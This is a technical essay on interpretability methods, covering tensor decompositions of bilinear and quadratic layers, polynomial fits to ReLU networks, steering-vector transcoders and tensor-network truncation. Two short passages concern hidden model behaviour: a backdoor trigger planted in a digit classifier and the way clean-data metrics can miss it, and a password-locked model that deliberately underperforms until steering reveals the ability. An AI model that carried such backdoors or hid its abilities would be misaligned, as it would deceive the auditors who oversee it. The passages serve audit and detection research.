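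In a smaller experiment with p = 7 and 20 hidden units, training produced exactly six units per frequency. When Tian removed the part of the loss that penalises the varying waves from each number's own square, training produced exactly three per frequency, with phases 120° apart. Since reversing a reading direction only changes a sign, this is the evenly spaced triple from the penalty example.

Tian also proves a general form of the rotation argument. Rotating the phases of both inputs at any frequency, and compensating at the output, turns one perfect solution into another. To compare trained networks with the theory, Tian first removed these rotations. The remaining free parameters were far from uniform, with a strong bias toward symmetric arrangements, and training never produced some arrangements that are equally exact. This is evidence that training makes some spacings between units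 more likely than others, even among equally exact solutions. The overall orientation probably comes from the random starting weights, given Gromov's roughly random phases, but neither experiment tests this directly.

Square activations simplify the theory, but other activations may behave somewhat differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses ReLU for most of its experiments and squares for its theory. Gromov found that the same formula for the weights works with ReLU but needs more hidden units to reach full accuracy.

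Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 226 inputs and 64 hidden units on the task with p = 113. They trained it for 100,000 steps on 60% of the 12,769 pairs. At three units per frequency, the layer has room for 21 of the 56 frequencies. It fitted the training pairs almost at once but only later jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on the others, a delay that researchers call grokking.

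They then used their similarity measure for weight tensors to compare saved copies of the network from different points in training. The resulting matrix has three blocks along its diagonal, for the starting weights, the memorising phase and the final solution. The frequencies in the weights kept changing until near the end of training, well after accuracy on the unseen pairs had become perfect.

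The similarity measure ignores differences in weights that leave the function unchanged, so two layers with the same planes but different triples of products inside them would count as identical. This is appropriate for finding when the function stops changing, but it also means we can't tell from the three blocks whether individual directions are stable.

### Planes in language models

Language models have no known table of answers to decompose, so the evidence for planes is less direct. It comes mainly from bilinear autoencoders, which analyse a model's activations, the vectors that it computes while processing text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x from a few directions in a learned dictionary. A bilinear autoencoder rebuilds the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of x, from a dictionary of symmetric matrices:

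xxᵀ ≈ Σ_i z_i W_i, with z_i = xᵀW_i x

Dooms and colleagues set out three hypotheses about these matrices. Under the atomic hypothesis, each W_i is a single square, wwᵀ, so a unit responds to one direction. The composite hypothesis allows a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared pool of directions. In their experiments, 8,192 units shared 16,384 directions, and each unit used about 16 of them on average. The quadratic hypothesis removes the limit on how many directions a unit combines.

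A composite unit can represent a plane without specifying particular directions inside it. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ is the same for every such pair in the same plane. Dooms and colleagues point out that a composite of two directions can capture a circle, and one of three directions a sphere. An autoencoder with one direction per unit would have to divide the same shape among several units.

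In tests on every second layer of a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, quadratic units reconstructed xxᵀ best, followed by composite units and then atomic units. Smaller tests on Gemma and Llama models gave the same ranking. This is only weak evidence for planes, because composite units are more flexible than atomic units, quadratic units are more flexible still, and a more flexible model usually fits better. The units themselves are more informative. One responds to specific years, and another places uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers selected these examples, but they also show a small sample chosen by index, in which some units are mainly linear and others contain clusters.

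The subspaces are also more reproducible than the units, as the earlier comparison of autoencoders with different sparsity penalties suggested. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the method. Autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights were over 99% similar as whole maps from xxᵀ to its reconstruction. When the sparsity penalty varied, a unit-by-unit comparison gave scores of only 0.5 to 0.6. But because the units overlap, even an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure, so the mismatch is smaller than it sounds.

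Dooms and Gauderis argue that the consistency of the whole matters more. Mixing or rotating the units of a bilinear autoencoder gives other quadratic units that are just as easy to analyse, so no set of units is privileged. Their argument is reasonable for a frequency's plane, where the choice of directions is arbitrary. It is less convincing for the two overlapping features a and b from the earlier example, since rotating their plane would hide two steps that the layer carries out separately.

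### Blocks can have the wrong size

A decomposition into blocks instead of rank-one terms can still be misspecified, because the analyst must choose the block size. Four-dimensional blocks with two frequencies each would also fit modular addition exactly, however the frequencies are paired. There are three ways to pair four frequencies and more than 10³⁶ ways to pair 56, and none of the pairs corresponds to a step of the computation. A single block that covers every dimension is unique, but it only restates the whole tensor.

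A planar block can also be too large. The layer a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b from the earlier example lies in one plane on each index, so one planar block reproduces it exactly, and the plane is unique. An analyst who relied on this decomposition would report one two-dimensional step, although the layer has two steps, each with its own direction.

A best fit can be unique even when the block size is wrong. The uniqueness theorem of Qi and colleagues holds for blocks of any size, so over the complex numbers a typical tensor has a unique best fit with planar blocks and another with three-dimensional blocks, even if its computation uses neither.

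The autoencoder results illustrate how much the assumed form matters, because the typical size of a block depended on a limit on mixing that the researchers chose. Five dimensions captured most units well with the limit, but without it most units spread over nearly all dimensions of the same model's activations. Dooms and colleagues infer that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless the method requires it. They also suspect that their composite units are too small, since the quadratic ones reconstructed the activations better.

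The eigenvalue test can show whether an exact 2×2×2 block splits further. The block splits into two rank-one terms if its eigenvalues are real and different, as for the features a and b, but not if they are complex, as in modular addition. The test becomes unreliable when the eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a small error in the weights can then turn real eigenvalues into complex ones. Larger blocks have no equally short test, but an analyst can try to fit each one with smaller blocks and check whether the residual stays at zero.

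## Quadratic formulas fitted to ReLU networks and transformer layers

When a network's activation function is not a polynomial, its weights don't define an exact tensor, but an analyst can fit a polynomial to the network's outputs and decompose the polynomial's tensor instead. This method approximates the network with a polynomial and then the polynomial with a list of factors, so even factors that reproduce the polynomial perfectly may describe the network badly.

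### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, fit linear and quadratic formulas to networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the activation function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. They look for the polynomial g that minimises the average squared error, E‖f(x) − g(x)‖². The average depends on how the inputs are distributed, and they assume a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance. Their reason is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it assumes as little as possible about the data beyond those two statistics.

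When g is linear, this is ordinary regression, with slopes Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]. One would normally estimate the covariances from samples, but Gaussian inputs make an exact calculation possible. The input to a hidden unit, y = w·x + b, is then Gaussian too, and Stein's lemma gives

Cov[φ(y), x_j] = Cov[y, x_j] · E[φ′(y)].

The last factor is an integral over a single variable. For ReLU, it is simply the probability that y is positive.

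For a quadratic g, Belrose and Rigg add every product x_i x_j to the regressors and run the same regression. This requires averages such as E[φ(y) x_i x_j]. To compute them, they split each x_i into a part linear in y and a remainder independent of y, which again leaves only integrals over one variable. They also derive formulas for gated layers and for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

The main obstacle is the size of the regression. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and products of pixels, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Solving the regression at this size is impractical unless the inputs have special structure. For example, if they are standard normal (independent, with mean 0 and variance 1), the matrix is diagonal and the regression is easy.

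### One ReLU unit

A ReLU unit outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For standard normal z, the best quadratic is

0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The quadratic formula explains 96.7% of the variance in the unit's output, compared with 73.3% for the best linear formula. But it is wrong far from the mean. It gives 0.49 at z = −3 and 4.4 at z = −6, where the unit gives 0 in both cases. Only about one input in 740 lies below −3, so these errors hardly affect the average error.

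The coefficient of z² is half the unit's average second derivative. ReLU is straight on both sides of zero, so all its curvature is at the kink, and the average second derivative equals the probability density of z at zero. For a standard normal, that density is 0.399, so the coefficient is 0.199.

If the mean of z moves from 0 to 2, the density at the kink falls to 0.054 and the coefficient to 0.027, although the unit hasn't changed. The new quadratic explains 99.6% of the variance, more than before. Nearly all of this comes from its linear part, because the unit is now on for 98% of inputs and is therefore almost linear. Explaining more variance doesn't make the quadratic term a better description of the unit.

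### From single units to layers

The same calculation applies to every unit in a ReLU layer. With Gaussian inputs, the quadratic part of the best fit is the tensor

½ Σ_h p_h d_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ w_h,

where hidden unit h reads along w_h and writes along d_h, and p_h is the density of its input at the kink. As in a bilinear layer, this is already a CP decomposition with one term per hidden unit. A different Gaussian changes only the strengths p_h.

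However, eigenvectors and shorter sums depend on those strengths. Suppose two ReLU units read features a and b, 60° apart, and the layer adds their outputs. If a·x and b·x both have mean 0 and variance 1, the quadratic part is proportional to aaᵀ + bbᵀ, whose top eigenvector, as before, is the bisector. If the mean of b·x rises to 2 while the mean of a·x stays at 0, the term for b shrinks to 14% of the term for a, and the top eigenvector moves to 3.6° from a. If the mean of a·x rises instead, the top eigenvector is 3.6° from b. The two shifted datasets thus give top eigenvectors 53° apart, although the network's weights have not changed.

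A good fit to each unit doesn't guarantee a good fit to the layer. Two ReLU units with inputs z and −z add up to |z|, and the best quadratic explains only 87.6% of its variance. The units' linear parts cancel, leaving the absolute-value parts, which a quadratic fits less well.

Gated layers, such as SwiGLU, multiply an activated reading by a plain one, as in ReLU(w·x)(v·x). *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) points out that they are piecewise quadratic, whereas ordinary ReLU layers are piecewise linear. This might suggest that a single quadratic would fit gated units better, but for one unit it can do worse. If the two readings are independent and standard normal, the best quadratic is

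(0.399 + 0.5 w·x)(v·x),

which explains 82% of the variance. It cannot switch the product off for half of the inputs, so it includes the product at half strength for all of them.

The strength of a gated unit's product term equals the probability that the gate is open, so moving the mean of w·x from 0 to 2 raises the strength from 0.5 to 0.98. The same shift nearly removes a ReLU unit from the quadratic part.

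*Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that two gated units, one with input x and the other with input −x, add up to exactly x², whether the gate uses ReLU or the smoother Swish. How closely a layer matches a quadratic therefore depends on how its units combine, so the analyst has to measure the error for the whole layer.

Engineers sometimes build a quadratic into the network because it takes less computation when the data must stay private. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a review of such systems, describes two that replace GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. This is far from the least-squares quadratic for standard normal inputs, which is about 0.212x² + 0.5x + 0.071. At x = 0, the engineers' formula gives 0.5 where GELU gives 0. The replacement can still work because engineers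 train the model further with the new formula in place. Good accuracy after this training is evidence that a quadratic network can do the task, but it doesn't show how the original network did it.

### A digit classifier during training

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits and saved copies during training. They fitted a linear and a quadratic formula to each copy, for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that matched the mean and covariance of each digit's images. The exact quadratic solution would have taken too much computation, so they started from the closed-form solution for standard normal inputs and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. This regression has no local minima other than the global one, so the result should be close to the best quadratic.

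Both formulas' fit to the network improved during the first few hundred training steps. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the variance that the linear formula left unexplained began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic formula's unexplained variance stayed almost constant over this period. Belrose and Rigg infer that the network was moving from linear features to mostly quadratic ones. The early improvement disappeared when they measured the gap between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it depends on the measure of error.

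At the end of training, the quadratic still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs for images sampled from the mixture. People find these images hard to tell from real digits, so the mixture is a reasonable stand-in, but the network may respond to details that the mixture lacks.

In a longer training run, Belrose and Rigg followed the top eigenvector of the quadratic for the digit 3. This quadratic feature emerged from noise later than the corresponding linear feature. Both were easiest to recognise between about steps 4,000 and 16,000, after which the network began to overfit. Late in training, the quadratic feature developed visual artefacts.

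Overfitting is a plausible cause, and Pearce and colleagues saw something similar in bilinear classifiers trained without noise. But the fit may also contribute. Some pixels hardly vary between images, so errors in their coefficients barely affect the loss, and gradient descent leaves these coefficients close to their starting values. Those values came from standard normal inputs, in which every pixel varies equally. Some of the artefacts might therefore describe the network's response to noise absent from real digits.

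The most convincing experiment used the original network. Belrose and Rigg applied a singular value decomposition to the slopes of the linear formula, which gave ten perpendicular input directions, since there are ten digits. They then removed the leading directions from every test image. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, left its accuracy close to chance, although people could still read the images. As more directions were removed, the network's accuracy fell by almost the same amount as that of its linear and quadratic approximations.

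This is strong evidence that the network relies on the subspace that the linear formula found, and that the approximation predicts the network's behaviour on altered images. As with the truncated eigenvectors of the bilinear classifier, it is not evidence for the individual directions. It also does not test the quadratic eigenvectors, because the directions came from the linear fit. Removing a subspace built from the average images of the ten digits might do similar damage, in which case part of the effect would come from the data and not from anything specific to this network.

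### Which errors count

The input distribution affects a decomposition twice: when the analyst fits the polynomial, and again when a shorter sum of factors replaces it. The simplest choice for the second step is the plain norm of the symmetrised weights, which needs no inputs at all. For two quadratic forms xᵀSx and xᵀTx, the corresponding inner product is tr(ST), where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Gaussian metric of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which averages the product of the two outputs over standard normal inputs, instead gives

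2 tr(ST) + tr(S) tr(T).

The additional term involves the average outputs, because the average of xᵀSx is tr(S).

Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* that no input distribution reproduces the plain norm. Even with two inputs, the plain norm treats x₁² and x₂² as perpendicular, so the average of x₁²x₂² would have to be zero. But it also gives x₁x₂ a positive length, so the same average would have to be positive.

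They also show that the best approximation of a symmetric matrix by r squares depends on the metric. Under the plain norm, the best fit keeps the r eigenvalues largest in absolute value. Under the Gaussian metric, the best fit still uses eigenvectors of the original matrix, but it shifts each eigenvalue it keeps by the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by r + 2.

For example, if a matrix has eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5 and the formula is limited to three squares, both metrics keep the eigenvectors for −4, 3 and 5. The dropped eigenvalues sum to −1, so the Gaussian metric changes the three strengths to −4.2, 2.8 and 4.8, which partly makes up for the average output of the missing squares. If the formula also has a free constant, as Belrose and Rigg's does, the constant accounts for that average instead, and the two metrics give the same factors.

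Without a constant term, the two metrics can lead to different eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 2, 1.9 and −2.1 and the fit is limited to one square, the best fit under the plain norm uses the eigenvector for −2.1. The best fit under the Gaussian metric uses the eigenvector for 2, because the other two squares nearly cancel on average. Each fit is uniquely best under its metric, and the two factors are perpendicular.

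Correlated Gaussian inputs change the eigenvectors too. The same theory applies after rescaling the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The resulting factors have uncorrelated readings, but their directions in the original coordinates are generally not perpendicular. This method would recover our features a and b, which are 60° apart, if a·x and b·x were uncorrelated and one term was stronger than the other. Rescaling therefore replaces the assumption that features are perpendicular with the assumption that they vary independently in the data.

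If the inputs are not Gaussian, even the eigenvectors of the original matrix may no longer be the right candidates. Arjevani and colleagues show that if the coordinates are independent but not Gaussian, the metric has an extra term that involves only the diagonal entries of S and T, so the choice of coordinate axes matters. For some of these distributions, they find matrices for which fitting one square has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 critical points with n inputs, whereas the Gaussian and plain metrics normally give n. With five inputs, that is 121 instead of 5. A critical point is a fit that no tiny change improves to first order, so training need not stop there.

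To test the practical effect, they trained a network of three squared units to imitate the matrix with eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5 on 50,000 sampled inputs, from 1,000 random starts. With the same training settings, the runs ended in 5 distinct solutions for Gaussian inputs and 42 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The theory predicts more variety for the evenly spread inputs, but those inputs are also smaller and produce weaker gradients, so some of the 42 may come from runs that had not converged.

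Real transformer activations are far from standard normal. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), which fits linear substitutes to the layers of language models, reports typical condition numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ for the activations. A large sample of standard normal inputs would have a condition number close to 1. The standard Gaussian metric counts errors equally in all directions, even those where the activations hardly vary. A fit under that metric can therefore use up terms on behaviour the model almost never shows.

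Measuring errors on real data avoids this waste but can miss rare behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of house-number images: a small black diamond in the corner made it answer 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They then scored how sharply several similarity measures separated copies of the network from before and after the change:

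| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Gaussian metric, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Gaussian metric, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to make them. A low-rank fit scored only on clean images could omit the backdoor with almost no increase in measured error. Scoring fits this way is reasonable for explaining everyday behaviour, but risky in a search for hidden behaviour.

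### A shallow network in place of ten layers

Interpretability researchers also replace parts of language models with transcoders, shallow networks trained to imitate the input–output behaviour of the part they replace. A transcoder's hidden units serve as candidate features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a purpose-built model in which each layer's output is a sparse sum of known vectors. The average cosine similarity between learned and true vectors was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder, which saw only the layer's outputs. So it helps to fit the whole input–output map, although the test model had the form that both methods assume, and ordinary models may not.

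In 2024 Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed a version for ten or more layers at once, called deep causal transcoding. Its purpose is to find steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when someone adds them to its activations. Let Δ(θ) be the change at a later layer after adding a vector θ at an earlier one, averaged over positions in the text and over a set of prompts. The method approximates this change by

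Δ̂(θ) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ σ(v_ℓ·θ) u_ℓ.

Each v_ℓ is a candidate steering vector, u_ℓ is the direction of its effect and α_ℓ is its strength. The function σ can be linear, a square, or exp(x) − 1. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses the exponential version as a baseline for its own steering method.

One could train such a network on random vectors θ, but in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every v_ℓ and reveals little about it. Mack and Turner therefore match the derivatives of Δ at θ = 0. They minimise

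Σ_k (1/k!) ‖Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²,

where T⁽ᵏ⁾ and T̂⁽ᵏ⁾ contain the k-th derivatives of the real and approximate functions, and R is the length of the vectors that the analyst intends to add.

The linear version uses only the first derivatives. These form a matrix, so the method has to rely on the orthogonality of a singular value decomposition, which also limits the number of features to the dimension of the activations.

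The quadratic version uses second derivatives, which form a tensor with one output index and two input indices. The fit is then a CP decomposition with terms α_ℓ u_ℓ ⊗ v_ℓ ⊗ v_ℓ, which can be unique even if the directions are not orthogonal. With 512 terms, the number Mack and Turner usually used, Kruskal's condition for uniqueness holds if the input directions v_ℓ are linearly independent and no two output directions u_ℓ are parallel.

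Even when the answer is unique, an algorithm may fail to find it. Standard alternating least squares, which updates one set of vectors at a time, tended to collapse onto a few strong directions. A modified algorithm makes the input directions perpendicular at the start of each round, although the factors it returns need not be perpendicular. A theorem guarantees that the general form of this algorithm recovers the true factors when they overlap little and there are far fewer of them than dimensions. The theorem assumes that the tensor is a sum of such factors, perhaps with slight noise. It doesn't cover the simplified version that Mack and Turner used, and no comparable guarantee is known for the exponential version.

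The loss has almost the same form as Gaussian least squares. For standard normal θ, the average squared size of a function is the sum over k of 1/k! times the squared norm of its *average* k-th derivative. Deep causal transcoding uses the derivatives at a single point instead of these averages. The difference is large for a ReLU unit, whose average second derivative is 0.399 even though its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. The difference is smaller for smoother activation functions, but derivatives at one point may still poorly predict the effect of a large steering vector.

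In the exponential version, R is part of the metric. Doubling R multiplies the weight on errors in the first derivatives by four and the weight on errors in the second derivatives by sixteen. A small R makes the fit behave like the linear version, which requires right angles, and a large R emphasises noisy higher derivatives. Mack and Turner use a rule of thumb to choose an R between these extremes, so the factors depend partly on that rule.

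### Why a good steering vector may not be the mechanism

The method assumes that ten layers act roughly like one hidden layer, with an error small enough to ignore. The fitting procedure doesn't check this assumption. When the squares in the loss are expanded, the squared norm of the real derivatives is a constant that the algorithm can leave out. It therefore returns 512 factors whether the shallow network captures 95% of the change or 5%.

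Averaging over prompts may also produce spurious factors. Suppose the layers square feature a on half of the prompts and feature b on the other half, with a and b 60° apart. The average tensor is ½(a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b). A one-term fit returns the bisector of a and b, as in the earlier example, although the model doesn't use that direction on any prompt.

Successful steering would not rule out either problem. The search favours vectors with large effects on later layers, whether or not the model ever produces them itself. Mack and Turner accept this because they want to find behaviour that ordinary inputs don't trigger, and don't claim to explain how the model normally works.

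Mack and Turner tested steering vectors on a model that other researchers had trained to answer mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model's accuracy was 65% with the password and 3% without it. Mack and Turner chose the best vector using 32 problems and tested it on 100 others without the password, and accuracy rose to 23%. This is useful to an auditor because it reveals a hidden ability. But the vector may act after the step that checks for the password, so we can't infer from its success how the model recognises the password.

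Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a small chat model write code, even on unrelated prompts. Because so many vectors work, the fact that one works is little evidence that the model normally uses it to decide when to write code.

This redundancy also weakens the uniqueness argument. Mack and Turner suspect that many input directions feed fewer output directions, and terms that share an output direction violate Kruskal's condition. If two such terms are equally strong and their input directions are perpendicular, the tensor determines only the plane containing those directions, as in modular addition. In this approximation, all vectors of the same length in that plane have the same effect on the later layer, so neither the fit nor a steering experiment could identify the original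 two directions.

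## Truncating a stack of layers written as a tensor network

The weights of a stack of bilinear layers combine into a single tensor that gives the stack's output exactly, whereas the shallow network in the last section only approximated the ten layers it replaced. An analyst can therefore simplify all the layers together by keeping only the directions between layers that matter most for the output. Those directions depend on how the analyst measures importance and what wiring they assume between the layers.

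### Two layers make a tree

Suppose one bilinear layer turns the input x into a vector h, and a second turns h into the output y. Each entry of h is a sum of products of two inputs, so the output is a sum of products of four:

y_k = Σ B_kab A_aij A_blm x_i x_j x_l x_m

Here A and B are the tensors of the first and second layers, and the sum runs over every index except k. In a diagram, B is the root of a tree, with two copies of A below it and four copies of x at the bottom. A tensor network is a large tensor written as small tensors joined along shared indices.

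Each additional layer doubles the number of copies of the input. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) calls such a stack a χ-net. The paper's main example has three layers, each with 256 inputs plus a constant 1, and the network has ten outputs. The full tensor would have about 2 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store, while each layer's tensor has only about 17 million.

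An analyst can still compute many properties of the full tensor from the small ones. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the inner product of two such networks one layer at a time, starting from the inputs.

### Gauge freedom and canonical forms

The small tensors are not unique. As with the digit classifier's embedding, we can multiply h by any invertible matrix M as it leaves the first layer and by M⁻¹ as it enters the second without changing the output. This is called gauge freedom. With 256 directions between two layers, M has 65,536 numbers that we can choose freely.

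For bilinear layers, the change replaces D₁ with MD₁, L₂ with L₂M⁻¹ and R₂ with R₂M⁻¹. The products L₂D₁ and R₂D₁, which connect the hidden units of one layer to those of the next, stay the same. Gauge freedom therefore affects the coordinates of the vector passed between layers but not the hidden units.

A canonical form is a convention that removes this freedom. The usual one first makes every tensor below the root an isometry, meaning that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1 when we flatten it into a matrix. Barthel, Lu and Friesecke (2021), in *On the Closedness and Geometry of Tensor Network State Sets*, point out that this still leaves a free rotation at each connection. The convention fixes this rotation by requiring perpendicular directions ordered by their contribution to the full tensor's squared norm. If all the contributions differ, the directions are unique except for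 their signs.

But this uniqueness comes from the convention, as it does for the singular value decomposition of a matrix.

### Truncating one layer or the whole product

The smallest tensor network is a product of two matrices. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by W₁ = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second multiplies the result by W₂ = diag(0.01, 1). Together, the two layers multiply the input by W₂W₁ = diag(0.1, 1).

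Suppose we can keep only one direction between the layers. The best rank-one fit to W₁ keeps the first direction and 99% of W₁'s squared norm. But the second layer shrinks that direction by a factor of 100, so the truncated network keeps only 1% of the product's squared norm. Fitting the product instead keeps the second direction, which is perpendicular to the first, and 99% of the product's squared norm. Each fit is the unique best rank-one fit to its target.

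A change of gauge can also change which direction the best rank-one fit to the first layer keeps. With M = diag(0.01, 1), the layers become diag(0.1, 1) and the identity matrix. The network computes the same function, but the fit now keeps the second direction instead of the first. A layer-by-layer fit therefore depends on the choice of gauge, while a fit to the product does not.

### The ODT algorithm

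Dooms and colleagues use the whole network's tensor to rank the directions between layers. Their algorithm is called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

1. Orthogonalisation starts at the input. It splits each layer's flattened tensor into a matrix R times an isometry Q, keeps Q, and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer. At the end, everything that is not an isometry is in the final matrix. In the example above, W₁ becomes the identity and W₂ becomes diag(0.1, 1).
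2. Diagonalisation works back from the output. At each connection it computes a Gram matrix, which records how much of the full tensor's squared norm passes through each direction. The eigenvectors are the new directions, and the eigenvalues give their importance. In the example, these are 0.01 and 1.
3. Truncation keeps the most important directions at each connection and removes the rest.

All copies of a layer in the tree are identical, so the algorithm needs only one set of directions per connection. The algorithm uses no data, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width.

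### House numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on greyscale SVHN images, which are photographs of house-number digits. A linear embedding turned each image into 256 numbers, three bilinear layers with biases processed them, and a final linear map produced ten class scores. The training images had added noise.

The network reached 85.4% test accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth. The χ-nets with one, two and four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points behind, so the abstract's claim of equal accuracy is somewhat overstated.

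ODT removed about 70% of the dimensions between layers without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Part of this was inevitable because the last connection feeds into only ten class scores, so at most ten of its directions can affect the scores. If all four connections have 256 dimensions, 24% of the total could be removed for this reason alone.

The researchers also compared ODT with a separate singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer. They used an effective dimension, which is small when a few directions have most of the weight:

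| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The contrast is clearest after layer 3, where the SVD counts 229 directions as important although at most ten can affect the output. This supports the global method, as we would expect from the two-matrix example. However, the table compares sizes in weight space, not accuracy after truncating with each method.

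After diagonalisation, products with the appended constant made up about 90% of the squared norm in the first two layers. These products pass on sums of earlier values without multiplying them together, so the two layers are close to linear. This is consistent with one layer of multiplication providing most of the accuracy, since a single bilinear layer already reaches 83.8%, against 23% for a linear model.

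The near-linearity also makes the directions easy to display. Dooms and colleagues computed eigenvectors of the last layer for each digit, as in the earlier single-layer method, and traced them back to the pixels. The top eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most prominent stroke. As before, negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against the digit, such as a stroke that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

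### Are these the network's own variables?

Dooms and colleagues report no test of this. They neither remove single directions to test their interpretations nor use a network whose intermediate variables are known. Their truncation experiment supports only the subspaces that ODT keeps, not the individual directions, as with the truncated eigenvectors of the single-layer classifier.

We can do the second test by hand. Suppose a first layer computes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and a final linear map writes them along unit output directions a and b, which are 60° apart. The Gram matrix at the connection has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of h₁ and h₂, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. ODT therefore returns x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² (up to scale), but the network computes neither as an intermediate value. A CP decomposition of the same tensor is unique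 and returns x₁² and x₂².

Ranking directions by the full tensor's norm causes a further problem. Consider a two-layer network that computes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ and then outputs

(x₁²)(x₂²) − (x₁x₂)².

The output is always zero, but the tree's tensor has squared norm 3/4, even after we symmetrise each layer, because the norm is computed as if the four copies of the input could differ. ODT would therefore find three equally important directions, although none of them affects the output. Symmetrising over all four copies would remove the part of the tensor that doesn't affect the output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid that step in deep networks because it would require writing out the full tensor and destroy the tree structure.

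### How truncation errors add up

Removing directions at one connection is an orthogonal projection of the full tensor, so the error of a single cut is easy to calculate. To see what happens with several cuts, let T be the tensor, P the projection for one cut and P′ the combined effect of the others. Then

T − PP′T = (T − PT) + P(T − P′T).

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so their squared norms add, and the projection P cannot make the second part longer. Repeating the argument shows that the total squared error is at most the sum of the squared errors of the separate cuts.

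In a three-layer χ-net, the connections appear 8, 4, 2 and 1 times in the tree, which makes 15 cuts. If each cut discards at most 0.1% of the squared norm, the whole truncation discards at most 1.5%. A ten-layer stack has 2,047 cuts, so the same limit per cut would give a useless bound above 100%.

The same argument also limits how far ODT can be from the best possible fit. Any network with the same number of directions at each connection has an error at least as large as that from any one of the cuts alone. With 15 cuts, ODT's error (as a norm) is therefore at most √15, or about 3.9, times the smallest possible. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives the general factor for a branching tree with d outer indices as √(2d − 3). The χ-net has eight inputs and one output index, so d = 9 and the factor is again √15.

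This worst case may be pessimistic. In *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition*, Leys, Meerbergen and colleagues (2026) truncated trees from the root down instead of from the leaves up, using random projections to save time. They proved a slightly weaker error bound than the usual one, but the error stayed within the usual bound in all their experiments.

This kind of truncation can have a small error relative to the best fit, but *Certified Quantum Schrödinger Control via Hierarchical Tucker Models* (2026) notes that it generally does not find the global optimum. ODT's directions are unique because the procedure defines them, and another network with the same dimensions may be closer to the original. The bound also concerns the tensor's norm, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

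### Trees have best fits, but loops may not

Limiting the number of directions at each connection of a tree avoids the problem of the layer with no best two-term fit. Cutting one connection separates the tree into two parts. If we flatten the tensor into a matrix, with the indices of one part as rows and those of the other as columns, its rank is the number of directions required at that connection. Barthel and colleagues prove that a tensor fits a given tree exactly when each of these matrices has rank at most the limit.

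A sequence of matrices of rank at most m cannot converge to a matrix of higher rank, because the determinants of all (m + 1) × (m + 1) submatrices are zero throughout the sequence and therefore zero in the limit. The set of tensors that fit the tree is therefore closed, and every tensor has a best fit in it. The canonical form also shows this, because the entries of an isometry cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, so the small tensors cannot grow without limit.

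This guarantee covers limits on the number of directions between layers, but not on the number of hidden units inside each layer. Limiting the hidden units limits the CP rank, so the earlier problem can return there.

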